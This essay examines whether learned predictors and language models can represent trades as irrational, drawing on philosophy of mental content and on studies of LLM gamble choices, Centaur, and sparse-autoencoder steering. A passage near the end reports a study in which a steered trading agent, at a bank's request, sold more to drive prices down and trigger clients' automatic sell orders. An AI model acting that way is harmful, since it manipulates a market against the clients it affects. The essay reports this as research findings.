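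Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) demonstrated the problem by asking a language model for specific past values of economic and financial variables. According to a summary in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025), the model often reproduced values from before its training cutoff almost exactly. Neither masking identifying details in the question nor telling the model to ignore later information prevented this. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* therefore proposes a statistical test of whether a model's apparent forecasting skill depends on what it has memorised.

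Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Forecasting With LLMs*, tried to reduce the bias by changing the model's internal activity. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates this activity into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable ideas. They first gave two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, old questions from a prediction market, where people bet on events and the prices show what the crowd expected at the time. They took a choice of the crowd's favourite as a sign that the model was reasoning from the date in the question, and a choice of an outsider that later won as a sign of hindsight. They then looked for features that were more active in one case than in the other.

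Next, they strengthened or weakened these features while the models did different tasks. In one task, the models had to name three companies that a firm might want to buy, as of about a year before it announced an acquisition. The actual target was usually hard to predict, so a model that named it was probably drawing on training data from after the announcement. In another, the models had to predict what would drive a drug company's growth, and any mention of a product that wasn't yet public was a sign that the model was using later information. Strengthening features linked to awareness of dates substantially reduced these leaks. In Gemma, only one of the five candidate features was useful. Weakening the features linked to hindsight had no useful effect in either model.

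Merchant and Levy kept only changes that left the models with at least 90% of their original scores on two general tests, so the improvement doesn't simply come from damaging the models. But some features seemed to reduce the bias only by confusing the model about which period it was in. Merchant and Levy don't regard the method as a complete solution.

On the prediction-market questions, changing the features had no reliable effect. Merchant and Levy suspect that the models had never stored what people expected at the time, so suppressing the outcome left nothing to put in its place. This is a serious limitation for judging past trades, because a model that avoids mentioning the crash of 2000 may still be unable to estimate what a well-informed investor should have expected in 1999.

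Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about events that haven't happened yet, as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) does with economic statistics before their release. A model's forecast today could later help judge today's trades. To judge someone who bought Palm in March 2000, a researcher would need a model trained only on text from before that date. Merchant and Levy note that existing models of this kind are much smaller than the leading ones and have had far less training.

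## What would it take for a system to represent an action as irrational?

Suppose a brokerage solves the problem of missing evidence by keeping a full file on each of a million past trades, recording what the customer knew, wanted and did. A panel of experts marks each trade as rational or irrational, and the firm trains a model to predict the experts' verdicts. The resulting model, the *perfect labeller*, is right about every new file that anyone checks. Since its accuracy is not in question, we can ask whether anything in it represents a trade as irrational, or whether it only sorts trades into two groups.

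### Four abilities

People who ask whether a machine can recognise irrationality may mean any of four abilities. The least demanding is *sorting* irrational trades from others. Suppose every irrational order in one broker's records came after midnight from customers who had been drinking, and no rational order came after midnight. A filter based on the time of each order would sort these records perfectly, even though it represents neither the drinking nor the customers' reasons for trading.

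A system might also have an *internal state that stands for irrationality*. Suppose a network learns to forecast customers' profits, and one of its internal numbers rises for the buyer with the horoscope, the trader who keeps swapping gold, silver and copper in a circle, and the client who buys at 90 against her own aims. The network uses that number to lower all three forecasts. The trades have little in common except that they are irrational, so the number plausibly stands for irrationality.

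*Judging* that a trade was irrational means applying a standard to it and taking responsibility for the verdict. A compliance officer reviews a risk-neutral client who paid 90 for the asset. She could expect 93.8 from it, but depositing the 90 in the bank would have given her 94.5, so he judges that she made a mistake. Then he learns that she pays 20% tax on interest but none on dividends or capital gains. After tax, the bank would have left her with only 90 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 93.6, so he withdraws the judgement.

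The last ability is *being guided* by the judgement. The officer, who doesn't get the tax break, is about to buy the asset for himself. He works out that he would do better with his money in the bank and cancels his order for that reason. Many investors conclude that they ought to sell and then don't, so someone can make the judgement without being guided by it.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic could grant that a learned predictor sorts trades and still deny that it represents any of them as irrational. The argument goes like this:

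1. Statistical relations in the training data fix a learned predictor's internal states.
2. Those relations do not fix the normative status of any trade.
3. A system can represent only what its states are suitably tied to.
4. So a learned predictor cannot represent normative status.

The claim that the data don't determine whether an action is rational draws on David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from what is to what ought to be without explaining how. A list of what traders did, however long, doesn't logically imply that any of them ought to have acted differently. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about behaviour in their proof about planners and rewards.

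Hume's gap concerns logical entailment, though, and normative status may still depend on ordinary facts. Gibbard (2009), in *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, gives the example that one ought to take an umbrella if it is raining and one would be wet and miserable without it. Most philosophers accept that two trades can't differ in rationality unless they also differ in some ordinary respect, such as the evidence behind them. Bare order records leave out the evidence and the aims, so the sceptic is right about those records. The panel's files include both, so the ordinary facts in them may well settle whether each trade is rational once someone has supplied a standard.

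The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises. Even if the data don't settle whether an action is rational, they might produce a state in the system that is connected to whether it is. A patient's symptoms don't settle which disease she has, yet a doctor who has only ever seen symptoms can form a belief about the disease. The sceptic therefore has to explain what kind of connection is needed and why a reliable correlation doesn't qualify.

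The claim that statistical relations fix the predictor's states is also too simple, because designers shape those states too, as Liu and colleagues did when they restricted what their orbit predictor could see. A more serious objection is that the data may contain norms. A language model's training text includes an enormous number of evaluations, many with arguments attached, such as "he should have sold, because he knew the accounts were false". A model can predict such text more easily if it tracks which considerations support which verdicts. Some evidence suggests that language models can learn rules and not only familiar phrases. In the invented-language tasks of *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026), every model showed some rule-following behaviour on all but the hardest rule.

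The sceptic can answer that such a model learns only what people call irrational. If nearly everyone in 1999 had called it irrational to avoid technology shares, the model would have learned that too. But the text it learns from also contains objections to popular verdicts, and general principles that those verdicts violate. A model could use this material to produce a case against the majority view. Text is therefore a much richer source than price records, but it remains unclear whether the model judges anything or only reproduces both sides of people's arguments.

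A machine can also find some kinds of irrationality without training. To detect the money pump, a program can draw an arrow from each asset to the one the trader would swap it for, and check whether the arrows form a loop. This kind of inconsistency is a formal property, so the program needs no labels or statistics. The sceptic's argument is about learned predictors, so it doesn't apply to this program.

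A dishonest dealer could run the same program to find customers to cheat. His list would contain exactly the same names as the compliance officer's, and nothing in the calculation marks a loop as a fault rather than an opportunity. So the program can identify inconsistent traders, and may well have a state that represents inconsistency, but this doesn't show that it judges them to have made a mistake. Philosophers disagree about whether people always have a reason to be consistent, for instance when a loop costs pennies and removing it would take a week of thought.

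### What makes a state stand for something?

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever it varies with. Under Fred Dretske's strict 1981 account, a signal carries the information that something is so only if that is certain given the signal and the background conditions. Few real detectors would meet this standard. Suppose that 500 trades in 10,000 are irrational, and that a detector flags 99% of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 495 trades correctly and 95 wrongly, so a flagged trade has only an 84% chance of being irrational. The perfect labeller's flag does meet the standard.

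Covariation can't settle what the flag represents, because the flag varies perfectly with irrationality, with what a competent panel would say, and with whatever facts about evidence and aims make a trade irrational. The covariation account also has trouble with mistakes. If the flag sometimes goes up for a sound but eccentric trade, then it varies with "irrational or eccentric", so on this account flagging the eccentric trade was correct.

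*Teleosemantics* (2016) records that Dretske was among several philosophers who turned to biological function in the 1980s. Another, Ruth Millikan, distinguished the producer of a signal from its consumer, and held that the consumer's behaviour determines what the signal stands for. Suppose monkeys dive into the bushes when they hear a certain call, and this helped their ancestors survive only when an eagle was overhead. The call then stands for an eagle, even if nervous monkeys often give it for a pigeon. Covariation couldn't explain why those monkeys are making a mistake.

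If the brokerage keeps the labeller because blocking flagged orders helps customers get what they want, then the flag's function is to mark trades that defeat the customer's aims. If the dishonest dealer selects an identical flag because it finds him victims, it stands for something more like "easy to exploit". If training selected the flag only because it matched the panel, one could argue that it stands for the panel's opinion. What the labeller represents therefore depends on its history as well as its internal structure. Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, credits such theories with explaining error better than their rivals, but says that this dependence on history makes them controversial. It is also unclear whether adjusting a network's weights is the sort of selection that creates functions.

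Function explains how a flag can be wrong, but it doesn't obviously explain how a flag could represent that somebody else was wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that defenders of these theories regard functional norms as descriptive, meaning that the norms concern what a thing is for and prescribe nothing. A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts are for, but it has not ignored a reason. A functional account is enough for someone who thinks irrationality is just the failure to serve one's own aims, because the flag can have that failure as its content. But anyone who thinks "irrational" also means that the customer ought to have done otherwise will want a further explanation.

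Wilfrid Sellars and Robert Brandom look for it in the practice of giving and asking for reasons. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (2022) credits Sellars with noticing the role of this practice and Brandom with developing the idea. In Brandom's theory, the meaning of a claim depends on what it commits the speaker to and what would entitle the speaker to make it. When the compliance officer calls the purchase irrational, he commits himself to saying that the client had a better option and that the same purchase would be irrational for anyone else in her position. After the news about her tax, he is no longer entitled to call the purchase irrational.

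If the perfect labeller is given a file without the tax details and then one with them, it will produce two different verdicts, each correct for its file. But it hasn't retracted the first verdict, because it was never committed to it. It also can't explain why the tax details matter.

A language model can at least produce the right sort of talk. Much of that talk depends on what Brandom calls *material inference*, in which the conclusion follows from what the words mean and not from logical form. "She needs the 90 next week, so she shouldn't put it in shares" is a good material inference, and a program that only looked for loops would miss it. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) suggests that models trained only on text may fit "hyper-inferentialism", on which links between sentences are enough for meaning. They don't fit Brandom's own strong version, which also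 counts links to perception and action. A model that reads live prices and places orders might come closer, though it would need to do more than exchange data with a market.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) sets a stricter requirement, arguing that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following its rule. On its account, following a rule requires belonging to a practice in which others can evaluate, correct and justify what one does. How much this excludes depends on what belonging involves. Users often correct language models, and the models often change their answers. The two sides disagree about whether a model that does so takes responsibility for its answer or only produces the text that usually follows a correction.

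Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett consider the question from an interpreter's position. Suppose a trader insists that she wants to make money, but keeps selling shares she has just said will rise and buying shares she has just said will fall. We might call her irrational after a few such trades, but after a thousand we would probably conclude that she says "rise" when she means "fall". Davidson argued that we can work out what people believe only if we assume that they are largely consistent and largely right about the world. On this view, treating someone as having beliefs already assumes a good deal of rationality, and we can recognise a trade as irrational only against a background of sensible ones. Every interpreter has to make the assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann found missing from the behavioural data.

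For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We could predict the labeller's output by supposing that it believes certain trades to be irrational, but we could predict it equally well by applying the standard to the file ourselves, so the supposition adds little. It would be more useful for predicting a system that also cancelled its own bad orders, warned customers and answered their complaints. Davidson required more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Claudine Verheggen reads him as holding that thinkers must be aware that they could be mistaken, and that they can become aware of this only by talking to someone else about a world they share. Even a very accurate labeller has no such awareness.

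### Adding 68 and 57

All these accounts take for granted that there is a fact about which standard a system is applying. Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein presents an argument that there is no such fact, even about people. The encyclopedia sets it out with an example from arithmetic. Somebody who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that he has always used "plus" to mean a different function, *quus*:

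x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

If so, going on as before means answering 5. Nobody believes this, but the sceptic wants to know what makes it false. Every sum the man has done fits both functions. Pointing to a rule in his head doesn't help, because the words of that rule could have a similarly odd meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke was setting out Wittgenstein's problem as it had struck him, not endorsing the argument.

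The problem can arise in markets without any strange functions. Suppose that interest rates were positive in all of the panel's files, and that the panel called a purchase irrational whenever the bank offered a better return. The bank then starts to charge customers 1%, so a deposit of 90 shrinks to 89.1. A risk-neutral customer with 90 buys something she expects to turn into 89.5, which is more than she would have had at the bank but less than if she had kept the cash. Her purchase meets the standard "do at least as well as the bank" but not "do at least as well as your best alternative", and the panel's earlier verdicts fit both standards.

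Kripke raised three objections to answering his sceptic by saying that the man means addition because he is disposed to give sums. First, dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to think about, and a quus-like function could differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if his dispositions fix what he means, he has correctly computed some other function. The third objection, which matters most here, is that "the relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive." A disposition determines what the man will answer, whereas what he means determines what he should answer.

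A trained predictor is little more than a large set of dispositions, one for each possible input, so Kripke's argument applies to it directly. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) concludes that a model based solely on finite past uses cannot capture what an expression means. But people have also used any expression only finitely many times, and Kripke's argument was about people. It counts against machines in particular only if people have something else that determines what they mean.

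Philosophers have made several suggestions about what that might be, and some would help machines too. Simon Blackburn replied to the point about finitude that an ordinary glass is disposed to break in infinitely many places, including Alpha Centauri, which no glass will ever reach. Perhaps a person is likewise disposed to give the right sum for numbers she will never reach. Paul Boghossian objects that a glass on Alpha Centauri could still be the same sort of glass, whereas a person who could handle those numbers would need a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't give her the potential to be world champion with the brain she has.

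Jared Warren deals with the problem of error by counting only the answers people give in normal conditions, when they are sober, rested and clear-headed. According to the encyclopedia, sober people could still be making systematic mistakes about some other function. To rule that out, Warren would have to define "normal" in terms of what they mean, which is what he set out to explain.

David Lewis thought that addition is the better interpretation because it follows the same rule for large numbers as for small ones, while quaddition contains an extra "or". Critics object that a speaker just knows what she means and doesn't have to work out which candidate is simplest. This objection is much weaker for the labeller, since nobody supposes that it has special authority about its own meaning. Lewis's reply therefore seems at least as promising for machines as for people. Simplicity is also more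 useful here than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, where the absurd explanations were about as simple as the sensible one. It is less useful for negative interest rates, because neither standard there is clearly simpler or more natural.

Another response is to accept that no fact about an individual settles what they mean by a word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes this "sceptical solution", under which we can say that a woman means green by "green" when her use of the word agrees with ours. The labeller has agreed with the panel on everything so far, so by this test we could say that it means what they mean. It might stop agreeing with them when the bank starts charging for deposits, but the experts might then disagree with each other too.

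John McDowell thinks the sceptic wrongly assumes that a person has to interpret a rule before she can follow it. On his view, people learn to follow rules by being trained in a practice, and no more basic explanation is available or necessary. Hannah Ginsborg goes a little further, arguing that to mean something by a word is to be disposed to use it in certain ways and to take those uses as appropriate, without needing to have grasped any rule that makes them so. Critics reply that this doesn't single out one meaning either. But her account does identify a difference between most people and the labeller, which apparently lacks any attitude to its own answers.

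### Describing a norm and accepting it

Gibbard takes Kripke's remark about normativity as a clue to what judgements are. In his 1990 book, he held that calling an act rational expresses acceptance of a system of norms, and from 2003 he described this state of mind as something like a plan. In his example, someone who says that our evidence warrants the theory of natural selection but Hume's did not is roughly expressing a plan to believe the theory given our evidence but not given Hume's. By the same reasoning, the officer who called the purchase at 90 irrational was expressing a plan not to buy if in the client's position, given her aims and what he then took to be her circumstances.

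One attraction of the view is that it doesn't require any normative facts. Railton (2009) observes that we can watch people criticise each other, enforce laws and consult rule books without seeming to come across a normative fact. If there are none, the sceptic about machines has set a test that people would fail too. Neither the officer nor the labeller detects a property of wrongness in the trade. They differ in that the officer has settled what to do in such a case, while the labeller never does anything.

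A trading agent comes closer, since its training has determined what it will do at 90 in a wide range of conditions. But that policy is optimised for the agent's own reward. To judge the client by Gibbard's account, the agent would need something like a plan for what to do if it had *her* aims, and a different plan for a client who hated risk.

Critics say that Gibbard has only moved the problem to the content of plans. Kripke's sceptic can ask what makes Glenn's plan a plan to write a fugue, rather than a plan to write a fugue until some future date and a novel after that. Anandi Hattiangadi and the encyclopedia entry both argue that Gibbard needs facts about meaning that his approach would deny if extended to meaning. Gibbard accepts that his theory is circular and asks whether the circularity is vicious. He proposes that questions about what a word means are questions about how to use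 it. A person's dispositions can then be part of why he ought to give a certain answer, even when he is disposed to get it wrong.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew a similar contrast in 1961, without relying on a theory of meaning, when he argued against the idea that stating a legal obligation amounts to predicting a punishment. Finnis (2007), in *On Hart's Ways*, quotes Hart's example of a red traffic light. An observer can treat the light merely as a sign that drivers will stop, but for the drivers it is a signal to stop, and so a reason for stopping.

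Suppose a fund forbids its managers to put more than 5% of their money in one share. A learned predictor could learn that holdings nearly always stay below 5%, and that managers who go higher soon get a call from head office. Hart called a view limited to such regularities the "extreme" external point of view, because it leaves out what anyone thinks about the rule. A more perceptive observer would report that the managers treat 5% as a limit and regard breaches as mistakes. Her view is still external, because she can describe their standard without sharing it. As Hart wrote, "Description may still be description, even when what is described is evaluation." A manager takes the *internal point of view* when she uses the rule herself and tells a colleague that he ought to sell because he is over the limit.

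The labeller can reach its verdict by forecasting what the experts on the panel will say. The experts can't all do this, because if each waited to see what the others would decide, there would be nothing to forecast. At least some of them have to decide what the customer's evidence and aims support. Hart made the same objection to predictive theories of law, which might suit someone watching a judge but can't describe what the judge is doing.

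Shapiro explains in *What Is the Internal Point of View?* that, for Hart, accepting a rule doesn't require moral conviction. People can accept one for any reason, including habit, self-interest or a pay cheque. Shapiro reads acceptance as a commitment to follow the rule, to criticise people who break it, not to criticise those critics, and to use words such as "ought" in doing so. A machine's origins in training therefore wouldn't disqualify it from accepting a rule. It is harder to say whether a machine can be committed to anything, but each part of this commitment has effects that one could look for.

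An agent could obey the 5% limit without accepting it as a rule. If it stays below 5% only to avoid losing reward, and would go over if the penalty stopped, it resembles the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares about the law only as a source of punishment. If training has instead left the agent with a fixed tendency to stay below 5%, it has what Hart would call a habit. People don't normally criticise themselves for breaking a habit, and an agent that never treats going over the limit as a mistake hasn't accepted the rule.

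### Would human analysts pass?

The table applies each view to the perfect labeller and to a human analyst who reviews the same files.

| View | Does the labeller represent trades as irrational? | Does the analyst? |
|---|---|---|
| Covariation (Dretske in 1981) | Yes, but its flag represents the panel's opinion equally well | Not if she makes even occasional mistakes |
| Function (Millikan) | Yes, if the firm keeps the flag because it marks trades that defeat customers' aims | Yes, if she learned the skill for that purpose |
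| Reasons (Sellars, Brandom) | No, it can't defend or withdraw a verdict | Yes, if she can |
| Interpretation (Dennett) | Only in a thin sense, because the supposition adds little | Yes |
| Interpretation (Davidson) | No, it has no idea that it could be mistaken | Yes |
| Kripke's sceptic | No fact settles which standard it applies | No fact settles it for her either |
| Agreement with a community | Yes, as long as it agrees | Yes, on the same condition |
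| Acceptance of norms (Gibbard) | No, it has no plans | Yes, if she would plan to act differently in the customer's place |
| Internal point of view (Hart) | No, at most it describes the panel's standard | Only if she accepts the standard herself |

A human analyst does not automatically meet the standards for representing an action as irrational. Dretske's early standard is the hardest for her because it demands perfection, which a perfect machine has and even a very good analyst lacks. This is better evidence that the standard is too strict than that the analyst can't represent an action as irrational.

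A junior analyst who doesn't understand the files might keep his job by guessing what his boss will say. He sorts the trades well, but on Hart's view he is outside the practice, like the labeller, and Brandom would not credit him with much of a judgement either. An experienced trader, by contrast, might be nearly always right when she calls an order a mistake, but unable to explain how she knows. Most people would say she has judged the order. If she also drops the verdict when someone shows her a fact she had missed, Brandom could probably agree, even though she can offer little to support it beyond her record.

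So the views that exclude the labeller do so because of what it doesn't do with its verdicts, not because it is a machine or learned from data. The junior analyst doesn't do those things either. Kripke's sceptic holds the only view on which no amount of good behaviour would help, and on that view nobody, human or machine, applies a standard at all.

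## Do language models separate rational choice from typical choice?

Even if a language model has no standard of its own, it might still distinguish a good decision from a popular one. Researchers can test this only in cases where the two differ, because when most people choose well, a model that has only learned what people do will give the right answer too. They also have to rule out the possibility that the model has learned which decisions people praise, since its training text contains so much advice and commentary.

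The table gives four investors for whom these acts differ in various ways. The entries for common and praised acts are assumptions that a researcher could reverse by changing the story.

| Investor | Best for her aims | Most common | Most praised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs cash, and owns a winner and a loser with equal prospects in a country that taxes gains | Sell the loser | Sell the winner | Sell the winner, to "lock in a profit" |
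| Wants a safe pension, but has all her savings in her employer's shares | Spread the money | Keep the shares | Spread the money |
| Must pay a bill next week with all her cash, just after a crash | Keep the cash | Keep the cash | Buy while shares are cheap |
| Wants to be as rich as possible, has 1,000 to spare, owes 1,000 at 20% interest and expects 8% from shares | Repay the debt | Leave the money in the bank | Buy shares |

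A model that separates rational, typical and recommended choices should be able to say what would be best for each investor, what most people would do and what commentators would recommend. When a story changes, the model should change only the answers affected. For example, if the first story adds that investors now usually sell their losing investments, the model should change its forecast but not its advice.

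### Predicting other people's gambles

Gambles with stated odds are simpler to start with than trades because anyone can calculate which option pays more on average. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) started with 13,006 problems that offered a choice between two gambles, each answered by at least 15 people, and kept the 9,831 that stated the odds and gave people feedback. They then asked language models, either with or without step-by-step reasoning, to predict what a person would choose. The table shows how closely the predictions of two of OpenAI's models from 2024 tracked the option with the higher expected value and people's real choices.

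| | Correlation with the higher expected value | Correlation with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | – |
| GPT-4-Turbo, straight away | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4-Turbo, step by step | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, straight away | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 0.94 | 0.61 |

With step-by-step reasoning, both models overestimated how often people take the better gamble, predicting that they nearly always would. When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to choose in the participant's place, its choices had a correlation of 0.90 with expected value, so it gave much the same answers when choosing for itself as when predicting someone else's choice. Both models wrongly treated the rational choice as the typical one, although a sceptic might expect the opposite error from a model trained on human text.

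Part of the gap comes from asking for yes-or-no answers. A model that reasons step by step gives the same answer every time, so if 60% of people take a gamble, even the best yes-or-no prediction is off by 40 points. But asking for the percentage of people who would choose each option gave similar results, so the answer format can't explain the whole gap.

Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' answers were less rational but not much closer to human choices. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model sometimes weighed the probabilities correctly and sometimes ignored them. GPT-4o could also predict less rational choices when the question called for them. When asked what monkeys would choose, it gave predictions closer to actual human choices than when asked what humans would choose.

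The second experiment reversed the task: the models had to infer which objects someone liked from the set she had chosen. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those people drew from the same choices. Earlier research had found that people interpret one another's choices as if the chooser were rational, even though they often choose badly themselves. The models therefore resembled people's beliefs about how others choose more than their actual behaviour. Liu and colleagues suggest that the training text may be partly responsible, since editors remove mistakes and fallacies from books and articles before publication.

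This default is worrying for markets. A model that assumes buyers are rational could infer from a purchase at 90 that the buyer had good information, even if she had relied only on a horoscope.

### Reasoning models and conversational models

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) asked 20 language models to choose gambles for themselves, and compared their choices with those of 360 people and of an imaginary chooser that always takes the higher expected payoff. The models fell into two groups. The choices of leading "reasoning" models, such as GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated with the imaginary chooser's at 0.86 to 1, while those of "conversational" models, such as GPT-4.1, correlated at below 0.5. People's choices correlated with the imaginary chooser's at only 0.14, though this is probably because the gambles were ones that people tend to get wrong.

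The conversational models didn't imitate people well either. The highest correlation between any leading model and the human participants was 0.42. The models often changed their choice when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described a gain as a loss, while people were much more consistent. A model can depart from expected value in ways that people don't, so departing from it doesn't make a model human-like.

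Several of the open models came in pairs that differed mainly in their later training, and the versions trained for mathematical reasoning were consistently in the rational group. This suggests that the models learned to calculate, but calculating correctly is not the same as recognising when someone else has miscalculated. The evidence is also narrow, since every problem was a variation on three pairs of gambles.

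Another part of the study is closer to trading, because markets rarely state the odds. Ge and colleagues replaced descriptions such as "70% chance of $100" with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The choices of all the leading models became less like the imaginary chooser's and more like the human participants'. The change was moderate for reasoning models and dramatic for conversational ones. Some of it may have been reasonable. Twenty draws from a 70% gamble could easily include 15 wins, and someone who saw only those draws, and not the odds, would be right to value the gamble at about $75 instead of $70.

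### A model trained to predict mistakes

Centaur, by contrast, is a language model built to predict what people actually choose. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) started with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and trained it further on Psych-101, a set of written transcripts from 160 psychology experiments. The transcripts record over 10 million choices by more than 60,000 people, and the researchers trained the model to predict each choice, whether or not it was sensible.

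*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Nature, 2025) reports that Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, and did so better than psychologists' specialised theories in nearly every experiment. It also made useful predictions when the researchers changed the story around a task or gave it a new kind of task.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) describes results from a game in which players make two choices in a row to win a reward. Some people repeat whatever won last time, others plan ahead using what they know about where each choice leads, and many do some of both. Centaur reproduced this spread of strategies, including the inefficient ones. Its average score was equivalent to giving each choice people made a probability of about 60%.

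Psychologists disagree about what Centaur has learned. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism for how people decide and would probably fit any data with enough regularity. Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues at the University of Bristol tested Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times and found both considerably different from people's, according to the university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*.

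In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025), Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University suspect that Centaur exploits patterns in the data, such as people's tendency to alternate between options, without understanding the tasks. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* explains that they added the instruction "Please choose option A" to the questions. A model that understood the instruction would pick A, but Centaur did not reliably do so. When they removed the instructions altogether, Centaur still did better than chance, although it remained sensitive to context, according to The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human*.

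These tests are good evidence that Centaur can predict choices without using the task description, but they don't show that it always does so. Its training goal matters more here. If 70% of people take the worse of two gambles, Centaur's ideal answer is 0.7, which doesn't indicate that the gamble is worse. A programmer could compare Centaur's forecasts with expected values and list the cases in which most people choose badly. But then the programmer, not Centaur, would be separating the rational choice from the typical one, and she would have to assume that people wanted as much money as possible.

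### How to read a model's activity

A model might represent a mistake internally even if its answers don't mention it. While a language model processes text, its activity at each stage is a long list of numbers, and individual numbers rarely have a clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder*, the tool that Merchant and Levy used to look for hindsight, is meant to rewrite this list as a combination of recognisable features.

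The autoencoder is a separate, small network. It has an encoder, which turns the list of activity r into a much longer list of features z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild r from z. Training adjusts both to make the following quantity as small as possible:

(error in rebuilding r)² + λ × (sum of the sizes of the features in z)

The second term is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. Suppose a tiny model's activity consists of two numbers, and the autoencoder has three features. "Risk" contributes (1, 0), "earnings" contributes (0, 1) and "dates" contributes (0.7, 0.7). The activity (0.7, 0.7) could come from "dates" at strength 1, or from "risk" and "earnings" at strength 0.7 each. Both rebuild it perfectly, but the strengths add up to 1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is lower for "dates". In a full-sized model, the penalty leaves only a few features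 active for any piece of text.

The features have no labels at first, so researchers collect the passages that activate each one most strongly and usually ask another language model to describe what the passages have in common. To test what a feature does, they can *steer* the model by adding the feature's contribution to the model's activity, then see how the answers change.

### A brain scan for financial news

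In *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2026), Chen, Didisheim and colleagues applied this tool to Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, as it processed Reuters news about American companies from 2015 to 2024. From about 131,000 features, they selected the 5,000 most useful for predicting share returns and trained a simple model on them to forecast whether a share would rise the next day. A trading strategy based on these forecasts had a Sharpe ratio of 5.51, compared with 4.91 when the forecasts used Gemma's raw activity instead.

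Chen and colleagues sorted the 5,000 features into 17 groups, including sentiment, risks, technical analysis and dates. None of the groups was about irrationality. Gemma may still have a feature for it, because the researchers kept only features that helped to predict returns and left out 126,000 others. Even a feature labelled "irrational" would be weak evidence that the model can recognise irrational behaviour, because it might respond only to text that discusses irrationality.

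Chen and colleagues' steering results are more informative. Gemma classified 64.5% of the news items as good for the company, although the shares rose only about half the time. Strengthening a feature for positive sentiment raised the figure to 77.2%, and weakening it lowered the figure to 56.0%. Weakening it also raised the Sharpe ratio of a strategy based on these classifications from 3.87 to as much as 4.28. They conclude that the model was too optimistic, which seems right. But the feature represents positive sentiment whether or not it is warranted, and the researchers found the excess by looking at returns.

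They also asked Gemma to divide $100 between shares and government bonds, and it put an average of $38.45 into shares. Strengthening a "financial risk" feature reduced that amount to $29.55, and suppressing the feature raised it to $47.50. None of these allocations can be called irrational without knowing what the money is for.

### Is more risk more rational?

In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) started from a model's choices and looked for the internal activity that predicted them, whereas Chen and colleagues started from features and looked for their effects on choices. They gave a version of Gemma 2 a choice between two gambles with prizes of $0, $50 and $100, kept the one it chose, and replaced the other with a random new gamble. After 3,000 rounds, the gambles kept longest showed which mixtures of risk and reward the model preferred.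 The researchers then recorded the model's activity as it judged how attractive each gamble was, and calculated which combination of activity best predicted the preferences. Adding this combination to the model's activity made the model take more risks, and subtracting it made the model more cautious.

Two of their test gambles show why this combination doesn't represent rationality. In one, the model chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of $4,000, which is worth $3,200 on average. In the other, it chose between a certain loss of $3,000 and an 80% chance of losing $4,000, which is an average loss of $3,200. A risk-neutral person should gamble in the first case but not in the second. Pushing the model towards risk therefore improves the first decision and worsens the second, whereas a feature for rationality would have to improve both.

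Zhu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, comparing the model's activity for words about risk with its activity for words about safety. The resulting combination had little effect on the model's choices. A researcher looking for irrationality by comparing activity for words such as "foolish" and "prudent" might run into the same problem.

The effect of steering can also be hard to interpret. In *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026), researchers steered a trading agent into one of four emotional states, associated with gain, loss, credit and blame. They then gave it the same request from a bank to help push the price down far enough to trigger clients' automatic sell orders. In response, all four states, pleasant and unpleasant, made the agent sell more to trigger those orders. If they had tested only the loss state, the researchers might have concluded that pessimism caused the selling.

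### Signs of trouble before a loss

Some studies look for warning signs that a trading agent is about to lose money. In *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, Xue (2026) studied language models that made 52 weekly decisions about American shares, bitcoin and ether. Xue converted each model's written plans into lists of numbers that reflect their content, then compared the plans from the four weeks before a low point in the portfolio's value with the rest. In four runs, a simple classifier told the two groups apart with 76% to 91% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The plans also varied in fewer ways before most of the low points.

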